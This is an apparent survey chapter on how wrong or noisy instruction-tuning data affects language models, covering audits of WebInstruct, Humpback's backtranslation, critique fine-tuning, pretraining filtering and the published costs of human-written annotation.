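The random sample and the full set should have had about the same error rate, so the seven-point gap between them comes from size. Adding the 952 faulty examples to the 515 correct ones did no measurable harm, possibly because the faulty responses still met roughly half of their requirements on average. The full set and the correct subset did about equally well, so a team could pay up to about 2.8 times as much for a fully correct example as for an average one in this pool.

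Worked solutions to mathematics problems can be useful training data even when their final answers are wrong. In *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026) had a model write 48,000 solutions and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. Models trained only on the wrong solutions reached 97.7% of the accuracy of models trained only on the correct ones, though the wrong set was 16% larger. When only 512 correct solutions were available, adding five times as many wrong ones raised a small model's average score from 20.4% to 26.4%. Yu and colleagues argue that the models mainly learn how to organise a long chain of reasoning, which a solution can demonstrate even if it contains an arithmetic mistake.

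This tolerance depends on the kind of mistake and on what the model can already do. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work showing that isolated miscalculations do little harm, while logical errors that spoil every later step do much more. In the paper's own tests, a small Gemma model did better after training on wrong model-written solutions to competition problems than on correct human-written ones. But on a number puzzle that it could barely solve beforehand, the model scored 36% after training on correct solutions and 16% after training on wrong ones.

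Errors in the training data can also damage a model's reasoning while leaving many of its final answers correct. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on reasoning swapped between unrelated problems still correctly answered 82% of problems of familiar kinds, but never produced valid reasoning. A team that wants its model to explain its answers has to check the explanations too.

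### Why the tolerated error rate varies

How much a model can lose from wrong training responses depends on how good it is before fine-tuning. *RobustFT* (Luo, Luo et al., 2024) trained three models on data with 30%, 50% or 70% wrong responses and ran five tests covering general knowledge, biomedicine, finance and reading. With 30% errors, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, still improved on four of the five tests, while Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, which started out stronger, got worse on four. With 50% errors, both of the stronger models did worse on every test than before fine-tuning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 65.3% on MMLU before fine-tuning, 59.5% after training with 30% errors and 37.3% with 70%.

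GPT-4o was also a strong model before fine-tuning, yet it gave almost no bad answers after training on data in which 25% of the advice was wrong. Ouyang and colleagues made one pass through their data, Luo and colleagues made two, and Kaur and colleagues made several. Extra passes give a model more chances to memorise faulty responses, which may explain part of the difference in results.

The consistency of the errors may matter too, since only unrelated errors cancel out as a dataset grows. The sloppy responses in Kaur and colleagues' experiment all came from the same kind of request to a model, and repeated bad advice may teach the trained model to give bad advice in general. By contrast, the faulty responses in He and colleagues' data broke different requirements. No experiment here varied only the consistency of the errors, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

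Errors can also matter more as the dataset grows. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?* (2023), when each task had 50 or fewer training examples, models trained on prompts with misleading sample answers did about as well as models trained on prompts with correct ones. At 200 examples per task, the models given correct samples did slightly better. With less data, the models may have learned only the general form of an answer, so it hardly mattered whether the samples were correct.

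### How invented errors compare with real ones

Real annotators' mistakes tend to depend on what they are reading. For example, several people may mark the same sarcastic review as positive. *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models* (2022) found that models can learn such patterns from human errors, and that their robustness to random errors does not extend to human ones.

Studies disagree about whether real or simulated annotation errors do more harm. In *NoiseBench* (2024), on a task of finding names in text, models scored about 2.5 points lower on average with real errors than with matching simulated ones. *NoisywikiHow* (2023) found that simulated errors did more harm on a task of sorting text into categories. One possible reason is that the simulated errors in NoiseBench mixed up the categories that annotators tend to confuse, while those in NoisywikiHow changed a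 label to any other category with equal probability. Experiments with simulated errors can therefore overstate or understate the harm from real ones, depending on how the researchers generate the errors.

Experiments that add errors on purpose are also a poor guide to choosing a cleaning method. *Clean or Annotate* compared eight methods, which performed about equally well on the added errors but differed slightly more on annotators' own mistakes.

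All of these comparisons use labels from a fixed set, but written responses can go wrong in many more ways. A team that repairs drafts can run a more realistic test by keeping the originals. It can train one model on the original drafts and another on the repaired ones, with the same prompts and settings. The difference between the models will show how much errors by the team's own writers matter. The team has already paid for the annotation, so the test needs only computing time.

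## Audits of instruction data scraped from the web

A team that collects question-and-answer pairs from web pages has to estimate the number of errors by rereading a sample, unlike researchers who add errors on purpose and know how many there are. Estimates for WebInstruct, a collection of ten million such pairs, differ widely. One audit found new errors in 10% of the pairs it examined, while in a later check GPT-4o judged about 44% of the answers wrong. Both figures could be roughly right because they count different things.

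### Why errors increase as a dataset grows

Teams usually start with the best source they can find, such as an exam site with worked solutions. When those pages run out, they turn to less careful sites or lower the score a page needs to pass a filter. Each time they lower the cutoff, they add instruction-response pairs that are worse on average than those already in the set.

| Batch | Pairs added | Correct in batch | Total pairs | Total correct | Error share of whole set |
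|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best sources | 50,000 | 90% | 50,000 | 45,000 | 10% |
| Looser cutoff | 150,000 | 60% | 200,000 | 135,000 | 32.5% |
| Loosest cutoff | 300,000 | 30% | 500,000 | 225,000 | 55% |

The full set has five times as many correct pairs as the first batch, but 55 times as many wrong ones. If batch i has n_i pairs and an error rate of e_i, the error share of the whole set is

E = Σ n_i·e_i / Σ n_i.

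The error share, E, rises whenever a new batch has a higher error rate than the set so far. Growth alone doesn't raise it, since ten times as many pairs from equally good sites would leave it at 10%. E also understates the error rate of the newest pairs, since in the table 55% of the full set is wrong, compared with 70% of the last batch.

Human checking gets more expensive in the same way. At the earlier invented price of $0.30 per check, and with reviewers who make no mistakes, finding a correct pair costs $0.33 in the first batch, $0.50 in the second and $1.00 in the third. All three are less than the $2.17 for a written and reviewed example in the first budget calculation. Web pairs become more expensive than written examples once fewer than about 14% are correct.

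### How WebInstruct reached ten million pairs

Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *MAmmoTH2*, built WebInstruct from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without paying anyone to write or correct examples. Their procedure had five steps:

1. Collect 100,000 exam problems from educational sites and 100,000 random web pages, and train a simple classifier to tell them apart.
2. Use the classifier to find similar pages. Group these by website, and have GPT-3.5 choose about 50,000 of roughly 600,000 sites.
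3. Retrain the classifier on pages from the chosen sites, search again, and have GPT-4 screen the sites it finds. This leaves 18 million documents.
4. Strip out menus and advertisements, then have a language model, Qwen-72B, copy out any question and answer on the page. About 30% of the documents contained a pair, which gave about 5 million pairs.
5. Have Qwen-72B and a second model, Mixtral, tidy each pair and add any missing steps of reasoning. This produced 10 million pairs.

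The last step probably doubled the count because each model wrote its own version of each pair. If so, the growth from 5 to 10 million added new wording but no new questions, and a wrong answer on a web page could now appear twice. Even so, with the same number of training steps, a model trained on both versions did better on three of five tests than models trained on either version alone.

About 87% of the pairs are exam-style questions from educational sites, and 13% come from forums. Yue and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on each group separately. The model trained on educational pairs did better on four of five tests, including GSM8K, a school mathematics test, where it scored 58.0% against 51.0%. The model trained on forum pairs scored 0.4 points higher on the fifth, the science and mathematics part of MMLU. This fits the idea that a collection gets worse as it expands beyond its best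 sources, but the educational group was also much larger, which may explain part of the difference.

Training on all of WebInstruct raised Mistral 7B's average on seven reasoning tests from 38.8% to 52.8%, and accuracy kept improving as the number of pairs grew from one million to ten million. Training on about two million examples from public instruction sets gave a similar average of 53.4%, but many of those examples came from the training questions of two of the tests, which gave them an advantage. Training on WebInstruct and then the public sets gave 58.0%.

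Yue and colleagues also compared their method with human annotation. Their Llama-3 8B, trained on WebInstruct and the public sets, averaged 59.1% on the reasoning tests. Meta's instruction-tuned version, which the paper describes as trained on 10 million human-annotated examples, averaged 53.4%. But Meta's version scored higher on two chat tests, AlpacaEval 2.0 (22.9% against 18.5%) and Arena Hard (20.6% against 16.6%). Mined exam questions seem to replace human annotation better for reasoning than for conversation.

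### The audit of 50 pairs

Yue and colleagues measured quality by having people compare 50 rewritten pairs with the versions copied from the web. Rewriting improved 78% of the pairs and introduced made-up content into 10%. The researchers concluded that the dataset is generally accurate.

The 10% figure comes from five pairs in a sample of 50, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 21%, or between 400,000 and 2.1 million pairs in the full dataset. The comparison also measured only what rewriting changed. If the model repeated a page's wrong answer in better prose, that would not have counted as a new error.

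Errors can enter at each stage. Many web pages give a bare answer with no explanation. Copying the text can destroy formulas and layout, which the rewriting model can't restore. Rewriting can also change the meaning. In one case, a forum user wanted a tool that draws Venn diagrams automatically from a list of relations between sets. The rewritten question left out most of the relations, and the answer suggested updating the software. In another case, the rewritten answer to an economics question wrongly blamed a fall in exports on tariffs, which apply to imports.

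One pair that Yue and colleagues present as a success may be a more serious failure. A quiz asks which of four sentences is not an example of biased language and gives "I think I've been gypped" as the answer. The verb probably comes from "Gypsy", and many people consider it a slur against Roma. The model that added the missing explanation wrote that the expression doesn't target a specific group. A model asked to explain a given answer may justify it even when it is wrong, and the explanation makes the error harder to notice.

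### A second check of the same dataset

Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) gave a much less favourable account of WebInstruct in *Critique Fine-Tuning*, although two of them had helped build it. They call its answers "highly prone to noise" because nobody had verified them. GPT-4o judged about 56% of the answers in a sample of 50,000 to be correct. Elsewhere they put the same sample's error rate at over 50%, which is inconsistent with that figure. The 56% is the better number because it comes from a stated measurement.

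Wang and colleagues also read 50 of GPT-4o's critiques and found inaccuracies in about 20%, including missed errors and rejections of correct steps. Some of the inaccuracies were only imprecise explanations, but even if every one had reversed the verdict, between 24% and 64% of the answers would be wrong.

The two checks are compatible if most of the errors were there before rewriting. 44% of the final answers were wrong, and rewriting accounts for about 10 points of that, so roughly a third of the pairs would have been wrong when they were scraped. This estimate is rough because it combines a small human count with a model's grading. The human auditors in the first check may also have missed errors that can be found only by solving the problems.

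Wang and colleagues then trained three models, each on a different 50,000-example version of the data. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics tests.

| Training data | DeepSeek-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.3% | 37.4% | 37.8% |
| Raw WebInstruct answers | 16.1% | 20.2% | 35.1% |
| Answers that GPT-4o judged correct | 21.8% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| New answers written by GPT-4o | 24.0% | 36.8% | 50.4% |
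| GPT-4o's critiques of the raw answers | 27.5% | 48.6% | 57.1% |

Training on the raw answers made all three models worse, and Qwen2.5-7B lost almost half of its accuracy. Training on verified answers avoided this damage but added only one to three points over no training. At a pass rate of 56%, a team also has to judge about 89,000 answers to keep 50,000. Replacing the answers worked far better than verifying them for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but slightly worse for Qwen2.5-7B.

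Wrong answers can't explain all of the harm. Qwen2.5-7B scored 85.4% on GSM8K before training, 59.5% after training on the raw answers and 70.8% after training on the verified ones. Training on GPT-4o's own answers gave 77.4%, still below the starting score. The verified set may also contain easier questions, since the web pages and the rewriting models were most likely to answer those correctly.

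These results seem to contradict the large gains that Yue and colleagues reported for Mistral 7B. But Yue and colleagues trained on 10 million pairs, while these results come from training on 50,000. Mistral 7B also started from a much lower level. Before training, it solved 11% of the problems in MATH, a set of competition problems, while Qwen2.5-7B solved 50%. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, adding errors to the training data also hurt stronger models more. A team that starts with a strong base model in 2026 should therefore expect less benefit from unverified web answers than the 2024 results suggest.

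Training on critiques gave the best results with all three models. The model is given a question and a possibly wrong answer, and learns to write GPT-4o's assessment of that answer. The loss counts only the assessment, so the model does not learn to reproduce the wrong answer. With ordinary fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, WebInstruct was the worst of three datasets, scoring 35.1% against 37.5% and 47.3%. It was the best when the model was trained on critiques, at 57.1% against about 53% for the other two. Wang and colleagues attribute this partly to WebInstruct's wider range of topics.

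Critiques contain much of GPT-4o's own knowledge, so the fairest baseline is answers that GPT-4o wrote. Training on critiques improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 6.7 points over that baseline, and by 4.8 points when Wang and colleagues limited the critiques to about the length of ordinary answers. A team with noisy web data may benefit more from having a model comment on the errors than from deleting them.

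### Humpback: varying size and strictness together

None of these checks shows what happens as a team adds more pairs at a given level of quality. Li, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, tested this with a model they named Humpback. They worked in the opposite direction from WebInstruct, treating a passage of web text as the response and having a model guess the instruction:

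1. Take 3,200 human-written examples from OpenAssistant. Train one model to answer instructions and another to guess the instruction from the answer.
2. Cut web pages into passages of 600 to 3,000 characters, and have the second model write an instruction for each.
3. Have the first model rate each pair on a five-point scale.
4. Train a better model on the human examples and the highest-rated pairs, use it to rate all the pairs again, and train the final model on the new selection.

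| Minimum score | Pairs kept | Kept share | Average instruction length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 502,133 | 100% | 352 characters |
| 4.0 | 195,043 | 39% | 206 characters |
| 4.5 | 41,821 | 8% | 115 characters |

Li and colleagues then trained 7-billion-parameter models on increasing amounts of data at each level of strictness. GPT-4 compared the models' answers with those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The win rate improved steadily as they added curated pairs, but not as they added unfiltered ones. When they left out the human examples, adding unfiltered pairs sometimes made the model worse.

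The strict selection contained many low-quality pairs. An expert labelled 250 pairs as high or low quality, and 20% were high-quality. When the second-round model chose from these, 52% of its choices were high-quality, and it found 44% of the high-quality pairs. It would therefore have picked about 42 pairs, including 22 high-quality ones, and missed 28 others that were high-quality. GPT-4 did much better, with 88% of its choices high-quality and 92% of the high-quality pairs found.

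If those 250 pairs were typical, the unfiltered set had four poor pairs for every good one, and the strict set had about one. Using ten times as much unfiltered data would also have given the model ten times as many good pairs, yet the model didn't improve. In this experiment, the poor pairs apparently cancelled the benefit of the good ones at a ratio of four to one but not at one to one. The last batch in the invented table above falls between those ratios, with 2.3 wrong pairs for each correct one. But "low quality" here covers more than factual errors, and the filter also favoured short instructions, so the experiment doesn't show what error rate is safe.

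Models trained only on curated web pairs did no better than models trained only on human examples, but models trained on both did much better than either. The 65-billion-parameter Humpback, trained on 3,200 human examples and about 42,000 web pairs, won 83.7% of its comparisons with text-davinci-003. Guanaco, a model of the same size trained on 9,000 OpenAssistant examples, won 71.8%.

Mixing succeeded here, whereas Banerjee and colleagues failed to combine human and synthetic preference pairs. Li and colleagues added a sentence to each example instructing the model to answer either in the style of an assistant or with knowledge from a web search. The win rate was 66.5% when the model was trained with these sentences and given both in the test prompt, compared with 60.0% without them. Each figure has a standard error of about three points, so the benefit is likely but not certain.

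### Reading the scaling coefficient

Li and colleagues summarised how much each dataset gained from growth by fitting the line

w = α · log N + C,

where w is the win rate, N is the number of examples and C is a constant. The scaling coefficient α measures how quickly the win rate rises. Under this formula, each doubling of N adds the same number of points, α · log 2. The last column below works out how many times larger each dataset would have to become to gain as much as Humpback's data gains from doubling.

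| Dataset | Where the responses came from | α | Growth that matches one doubling of Humpback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humpback | People and selected web text | 6.95 | 2 times |
| WizardLLM | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 5.69 | 2.3 times |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-4 | 5.40 | 2.4 times |
| Vicuna | ChatGPT and GPT-4 | 4.53 | 2.9 times |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 4.43 | 3.0 times |
| LIMA | Community sites and researchers | 2.86 | 5.4 times |
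| Alpaca | An earlier OpenAI model | 1.99 | 11 times |
| FLAN v2 | Existing language benchmarks | 0.22 | Over a billion times |

The two Alpaca rows are the most informative because they best isolate response quality. When GPT-4 rewrote the responses to the Alpaca instructions, α rose from 1.99 to 5.40. Better responses made each additional example more valuable, as judged by GPT-4, which may have been biased towards its own writing.

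A good dataset can have a low α, because a set whose first few hundred examples already give a good model has less room to improve, and α doesn't include that starting level. LIMA's estimate is weak because the dataset has only 1,000 examples. The experiment used sizes of 100, 800, 1,600 and so on up to 51,200, so LIMA's line rests on two or three points. FLAN's score mostly reflects the test, since FLAN's short benchmark answers prepare a model poorly for open-ended chat.

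The formula also has no maximum, so it can't hold at every dataset size. Li and colleagues saw no levelling off at 40,000 curated pairs, but they selected those pairs with a fixed cutoff. To collect many more pairs, a team would need either more web pages or a looser cutoff, and a looser cutoff would probably lower α.

### Where models have replaced human cleaning

Later projects rely less on the answers given on web pages. *VisualWebInstruct* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2025) used image search to find web pages with science and mathematics problems that include diagrams. The researchers extracted 421,320 questions, and a model rejected 14% of them as invalid. More than half of the questions had no answer, often because the site hid it behind a membership or a button. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o write four answers to each question and kept the question only if more than half of the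 answers agreed. This check filters out random mistakes, but it misses mistakes that GPT-4o makes consistently.

If the web page had an answer, another model compared it with GPT-4o's, and Jia and colleagues kept the web answer where the two disagreed. This rule is questionable if web answers are wrong as often as the WebInstruct check suggests. The final 906,160 pairs cover only 257,201 different questions, about 3.5 answers per question, so the number of pairs again overstates the variety. Training on them raised one model's average on seven visual reasoning tests from 26.3% to 38.1%, but no experiment separated the effect of the cleaning steps from that of the new questions.

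Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, had a model write every response. In about two thirds of their pairs, the instruction contains a web page and a request to rewrite it. In the rest, the model guesses a question that the page could answer, writes its own answer, and then improves it with information from the page.

They compared this method with their own reproductions of WebInstruct and Humpback, using the same web pages and Llama3-70B to make 100,000 pairs with each. Llama3-8B averaged 7.3 on tests of instruction following before training, 10.0 after training on the WebInstruct pairs, 13.7 on the Humpback pairs and 28.2 on the new method's pairs. The comparison puts WebInstruct at a disadvantage because its developers designed it for exam pages and reasoning tests. Llama3-8B scored 24.2 when trained on a dataset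 that Llama3-70B wrote without any web pages, so much of the improvement seems to come from having a strong model write the responses.

With GPT-4o-mini as the writer, the score rose to 33.7. The whole set cost $38.57, enough for about 130 human checks at $0.30 each. People's instructions still helped, since a set of the same size scored 35.6 when half of its examples came from existing instruction collections, with new responses from GPT-4o-mini.

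*FineInstructions* turns about 18 million questions and requests from real users into templates, which a small model fills in with details from a web page. At least 80% of each answer must be text copied from the page, which leaves the model little room to invent anything. A judge model then scores each instruction-and-answer pair from 1 to 5, and only pairs that score 4 or more remain. Removing this filter generally lowered test results.

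| Project | Source of the question | Source of the answer | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebInstruct | Web page, reworded by models | Web page, reworded and explained by models | Nobody |
| VisualWebInstruct | Web page | Mostly GPT-4o | Models, by comparing answers |
| Web Reconstruction | Model | Model, with the page as material | Nobody, apart from removal of near-duplicates |
| *FineInstructions* | Users' requests, adapted by a model | Mostly copied from the page | Judge model |

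Models now do the routine work of finding pages, removing leftover web text, supplying missing explanations and rejecting poor pairs. They are less reliable at checking whether the web page was right. A model that copies carefully from a page also copies its mistakes, and a judge model may miss the same errors as the model that wrote the answer. People remain useful for supplying real requests and for measuring the error rate. Checking a random sample of 400 pairs would estimate that rate to within about five percentage points and, at $0.30 per check, would cost $120. Checking university mathematics would cost considerably more, but a team could still check a sample from each source once, before adding the source to the collection.

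Variety grows more slowly than dataset size. In *FineInstructions*, the number of different request templates in use grew roughly as the number of documents to the power 0.24, so ten times as many documents brought only about 1.7 times as many templates.

### Filtering in pretraining

However, *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, May 2026) seems to offer evidence against filtering. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto pretrained models either on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl or on one of five filtered versions, which kept between 2% and 50% of the text. Small models did better with filtered text, but models with at least 330 million parameters did best with the whole sample, provided they trained for long enough.

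Even obvious junk did little harm to the larger models. Mohri and colleagues added documents whose words were in random order. A 330-million-parameter model eventually did better with this extra text than without it, except at the largest amount they tried. A model can still learn from a shuffled sentence about France and Paris that the two words are related, because they appear together.

The compute needed to make filtering unnecessary rises quickly with pool size. Mohri and colleagues estimate that a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl would require about 10³⁰ operations, some 2,000 times as many as the largest pretraining run they cite. They still expect filtering to matter when compute is limited.

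There is good reason to doubt that the result applies to instruction tuning, which Mohri and colleagues did not test. Most of what their filters remove is uninformative or badly written, but they expect wrongly labelled data to be harmful. For example, they say a model that often reads "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn the wrong capital. They searched Common Crawl for pages related to exam questions in four subjects and found few that contradicted the correct answer. In astronomy, an average of 2.03 pages per question supported the correct answer and 0.14 contradicted it. Of the pages that did either, at most 8% contradicted it in any of the four subjects, whereas about 44% of the answers in the WebInstruct sample were wrong.

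Mohri and colleagues' explanation also depends on the model being able to distinguish good text from bad. They suggest that a large model processes the two with separate parts of its network, and their mathematical model assumes that they are easy to tell apart. In one of their tests, training on shuffled documents lowered the average loss over a whole text but not the loss on the first word, where the model has no earlier text to indicate whether the document is shuffled.

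A model cannot treat wrong answers in instruction data as a separate kind of text, because a question such as "What is the capital of France?" looks the same whether the answer that follows is right or wrong. A larger model may be better at detecting answers that conflict with its earlier training, but it is also better at memorising them. Labelling each example with its source, as Li and colleagues did by adding sentences to Humpback's data, could help the model distinguish answers that are more likely to be wrong, but only if some sources are much less reliable than others.

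## Project reports and surveys: what human-written examples cost

The budget calculations have used invented prices of $1.00 for a written draft and $0.30 for a check. Published prices for simple crowd work are in about the same range. Prices rise quickly once the work takes research or expertise, and few published prices include the cost of running the project.

### Published prices

*Dynabench* (2021), a paper on collecting test data for language models, gives cost estimates obtained privately from the makers of three datasets. For each dataset, workers read a sentence and write a second one that follows from it, contradicts it or does neither, and the price includes checking the result. For ANLI, the most expensive, the new sentence must also fool a language model, and many attempts fail. *DynaSent* (2020) set workers a similar challenge with sentences that express an opinion. They had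 up to ten attempts per task and needed about two.

Longer texts cost more. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic paid crowdworkers to try to make a chatbot behave badly in conversation. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid for short summaries of medical abstracts in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The most recent price, from *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (Donhauser, Fehle and colleagues, 2026), is for labels only. Three crowdworkers labeled each sentence from a set of German restaurant reviews.

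| Task | Year reported | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sentence, SNLI dataset | 2021 | about $0.50 | Writing and checking |
| One sentence, MultiNLI dataset | 2021 | $0.64 | Writing and checking |
| One sentence that fools a model, ANLI dataset | 2021 | about $1.00 | Writing and checking |
| One opinion sentence, DynaSent | 2020 | $0.30, plus $0.30 if it fools the model | Writing only |
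| One conversation with a chatbot | 2022 | $1.50–$1.90 | Workers' pay |
| One summary of about 100 words | 2023 | $1.00 | Workers' pay |
| One sentence labelled by three people | 2026 | £0.41 | Workers' pay and platform fees |

The $1.30 that Banerjee and colleagues used as the price of a human preference pair also comes from these conversations. Ganguli and colleagues put their crowdworkers' total pay at $60,000 or more. Dividing $60,000 by the 39,000 conversations in the paper gives about $1.55 each, while using the roughly 45,000 in the public release gives about $1.30. For a conversation, $1.30 is probably too low, since most workers earned at least $1.50 for one.

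This cost estimate may still be too high for a preference pair, because the worker chose the more harmful of two replies at every turn. A four-turn conversation therefore produced four comparisons at about $0.40 each. Even at that price, a human comparison would cost nearly 40 times as much as one of Banerjee and colleagues' synthetic helpfulness pairs, so their conclusion about small budgets would probably still hold.

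### Why labels, comparisons and written responses differ in price

Most of the difference in cost per example comes from how long each task takes. The table applies a wage of $15 an hour to the times that several projects reported or allowed. That rate was California's minimum wage in 2022, and Veselovsky and colleagues aimed to pay it for summaries.

| Task | Project | Minutes | Cost at $15 an hour |
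|---|---|---|---|
| Label a sentence | Donhauser and colleagues | under 1 | under $0.25 |
| Compare two short answers | Ye and colleagues | 0.5–1 | $0.13–$0.25 |
| Write a short answer | Ye and colleagues | 1–2 | $0.25–$0.50 |
| Write a 100-word summary | Veselovsky and colleagues | about 4 | $1.00 |
| Hold a conversation with a chatbot | Ganguli and colleagues | up to 6 | up to $1.50 |
| Compare two researched answers | WebGPT | 10 | $2.50 |
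| Research and write an answer | WebGPT | 15 | $3.75 |

The last two rows come from *WebGPT* (2021), which describes an OpenAI model that searches the web to answer questions. Comparing two answers is usually much quicker than writing one, but here it took two thirds as long. Before choosing the better answer, contractors could rate the answers' sources and mark how well they supported each claim. OpenAI required the whole procedure for only a tenth of comparisons and trained the model on the final choice alone. The extra steps may have helped contractors choose more carefully, but a team copying this design would need to test whether they are worth the time.

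A project can also get more comparisons from the same reading time. For InstructGPT, contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four responses give six and nine give 36. These comparisons overlap heavily because each response appears in several of them. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the reward model, which learns to predict people's preferences, overfitted when OpenAI shuffled the comparisons together as if they were separate examples. Ranking nine responses therefore provides much less information than 36 independent judgements.

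Written explanations are expensive even when the underlying question is simple. *Large Language Models in the Task of Automatic Validation* (2025) describes a project that trained a model to check a text classifier's output. The project used only 8,000 training examples with written reasoning, far fewer than it had with plain labels, because the reasoning cost much more to collect.

Kandpal and Raffel (2025), in *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, give a deliberately low estimate of the minimum cost of writing any text. They assume that people write 30 words a minute without stopping to think and earn $3.85 an hour, the median minimum wage across 167 countries. A 100-word response then costs about $0.21. By the same method, writing the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* would cost $85,560, but its 15th edition cost $32 million before printing.

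Wages vary even more than times do. Kandpal and Raffel cite annotation rates from about $1 to $50 an hour, so a 15-minute answer could cost from $0.25 to $12.50. The crowdworkers for *Safe RLHF* (2023), a project on training models to be both helpful and harmless, earned an estimated average of $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, roughly twice the local average wage or more. Anthropic paid its Upwork contractors $20 an hour. At $50 an hour, the $100 per example that Zhu and Kang assumed for SkyRL-SQL would pay for two hours of work, which is possible for difficult technical examples.

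There is little public evidence about the annotators who worked on newer commercial models. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers choose and prepare annotators, found details for InstructGPT but none for GPT-4 and OpenAI's later work. A team hiring doctors or lawyers in 2026 would get a better cost estimate from quotes than from crowdworker rates.

### What the prices leave out

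Ganguli and colleagues estimate that engineering, model training and running the models raised the cost of their dataset at least tenfold. By that estimate, each conversation cost $15 or more instead of $1.54. Part of the increase is specific to their project, which trained several chatbots for the workers to attack, but any project has to build or rent an interface, write instructions and answer questions.

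Hiring and training also cost money before anyone produces a usable example. OpenAI gave WebGPT's prospective contractors a paid trial of a few hours and checked their work by hand. Researchers completed about 100 comparisons themselves to measure how often contractors agreed with them. InstructGPT's contractors had an onboarding process, detailed instructions for each task and a chat room where researchers answered questions.

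The earlier formula for the cost per kept example left out these fixed costs. If they come to F dollars and the project buys n drafts, the full cost is

(F/n + c + f·r)/k.

At the invented prices used earlier, with full review and 60% of drafts surviving, each kept example cost $2.17. If hiring, training and guidelines add a fixed $5,000, a project that buys 10,000 drafts pays $3.00 per kept example, while one that buys 1,000 pays $10.50. Small, carefully written sets can therefore cost much more per example than the writers' pay suggests.

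Rejected work also adds to the cost. Ye and colleagues' writers answered 15 real prompts and three test questions, so a sixth of the answers served only to check the writers. Those who failed still received $0.75. If one writer in four failed, these payments would add less than two cents to each usable response, so the time spent answering and checking test questions would add more to the cost.

A few annotators often produce much of the data. Five of WebGPT's 56 contractors supplied about half of its data, and roughly 50 of Anthropic's 324 workers produced about 80% of the conversations. This makes supervision cheaper, because carefully checking a few people's work covers most of the dataset, but the data then mostly reflects those people's habits.

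The way a project pays its annotators affects the examples they write. Most of Anthropic's workers earned a fixed amount per set of five conversations, and some of them reused a template, asking for an insulting term for one group after another. This raised their hourly earnings but added little variety. WebGPT's contractors earned an hourly wage, which removes the reason to rush but means the team pays for slow work. DynaSent paid a bonus only for sentences that passed a later check. None of these projects compared payment schemes on the same task, so the best choice is still a matter of judgement.

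### How large projects chose between number and quality

OpenAI chose a small, screened workforce for InstructGPT. According to *Decoding Alignment*, OpenAI screened candidates mainly on how often they agreed with researchers about sensitive content and about which responses were better. About 90% of the contractors had an undergraduate or master's degree, and just over half lived in Southeast Asia.

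The screening did not make contractors agree more with one another. An unscreened group from the same suppliers agreed 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened group. The two groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at similar rates. This is weak evidence against screening, because the unscreened group supplied only evaluations and no training data. Agreement was also not the only aim, since OpenAI wanted people who could recognise harmful responses and were sensitive to the preferences of different groups.

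OpenAI also compared its 13,000 demonstrations with much larger public datasets. It fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from FLAN and, separately, on about a million from T0. On prompts from OpenAI's customers, these models won only 30% and 27% of comparisons with the model trained on the demonstrations. Much of this gap probably comes from the kind of task, since customers mostly wanted open-ended writing and brainstorming, while the public datasets contained many classification and short-answer questions. The comparison therefore can't show how much the care taken over each demonstration mattered.

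Meta made a similar choice a year later. *Llama 2* (2023) reports that the company set aside millions of third-party examples and used fewer, better ones from its own vendors, which notably improved the results. Meta stopped collecting at 27,540 examples after finding that tens of thousands were enough. The third-party examples lacked diversity and were a poor fit for dialogue, so here too quality and suitability changed together.

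At $1 to $4 each, 27,540 examples would have cost about $28,000 to $110,000 in wages, so Meta could easily have afforded more. It more likely stopped there because the money was more useful elsewhere. The survey *Multilingual Large Language Models* (2024) describes Meta's finding that model-written SFT data was competitive with human-written data, which let developers move annotation money to preference data. Raghavendra and colleagues' experiments later supported buying more preference pairs once a project has about a thousand examples.

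Volunteers wrote OpenAssistant's examples and Databricks employees wrote Dolly's, so neither project paid per example. Employees' time still costs money. At four to 15 minutes per pair, Dolly's 15,000 pairs would have taken between 1,000 and 3,750 hours, or less than an hour for each of its 5,000 contributors. Volunteers are cheaper, but a project can't easily direct them to dull or specialised tasks, and it has to build something they want to use.

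*Multilingual Large Language Models* notes that by 2024 models had written, or helped write, a significant portion of SFT data. The InstructGPT and Llama 2 figures (13,000 and 27,540) are therefore useful for showing how teams spent annotation money, but they are not good targets for a team in 2026.

### Whether paying more buys better data

Donhauser and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of kinds of annotator. They collected labels for the same 1,000 restaurant sentences from crowdworkers, students, an expert and the language model Gemma 3 27B. The easier task was to mark which topics a sentence mentioned, such as food or service, and whether the opinion was positive, negative or neutral. The harder task also required marking the exact words that referred to each topic.

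Crowdworkers and students worked in groups of three, and Gemma labelled everything five times. In both cases, a majority vote decided the final labels. The researchers then trained several models on each set and tested them on 924 sentences that two experienced annotators had labelled. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for Llama 3.1 8B and the average agreement between annotators, also measured by F1.

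| Source of labels | Model score, easier task | Model score, harder task | Agreement, easier task | Agreement, harder task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 85.6 | 65.5 | 79 | 32 |
| Students | 85.7 | 69.3 | 63 | 51 |
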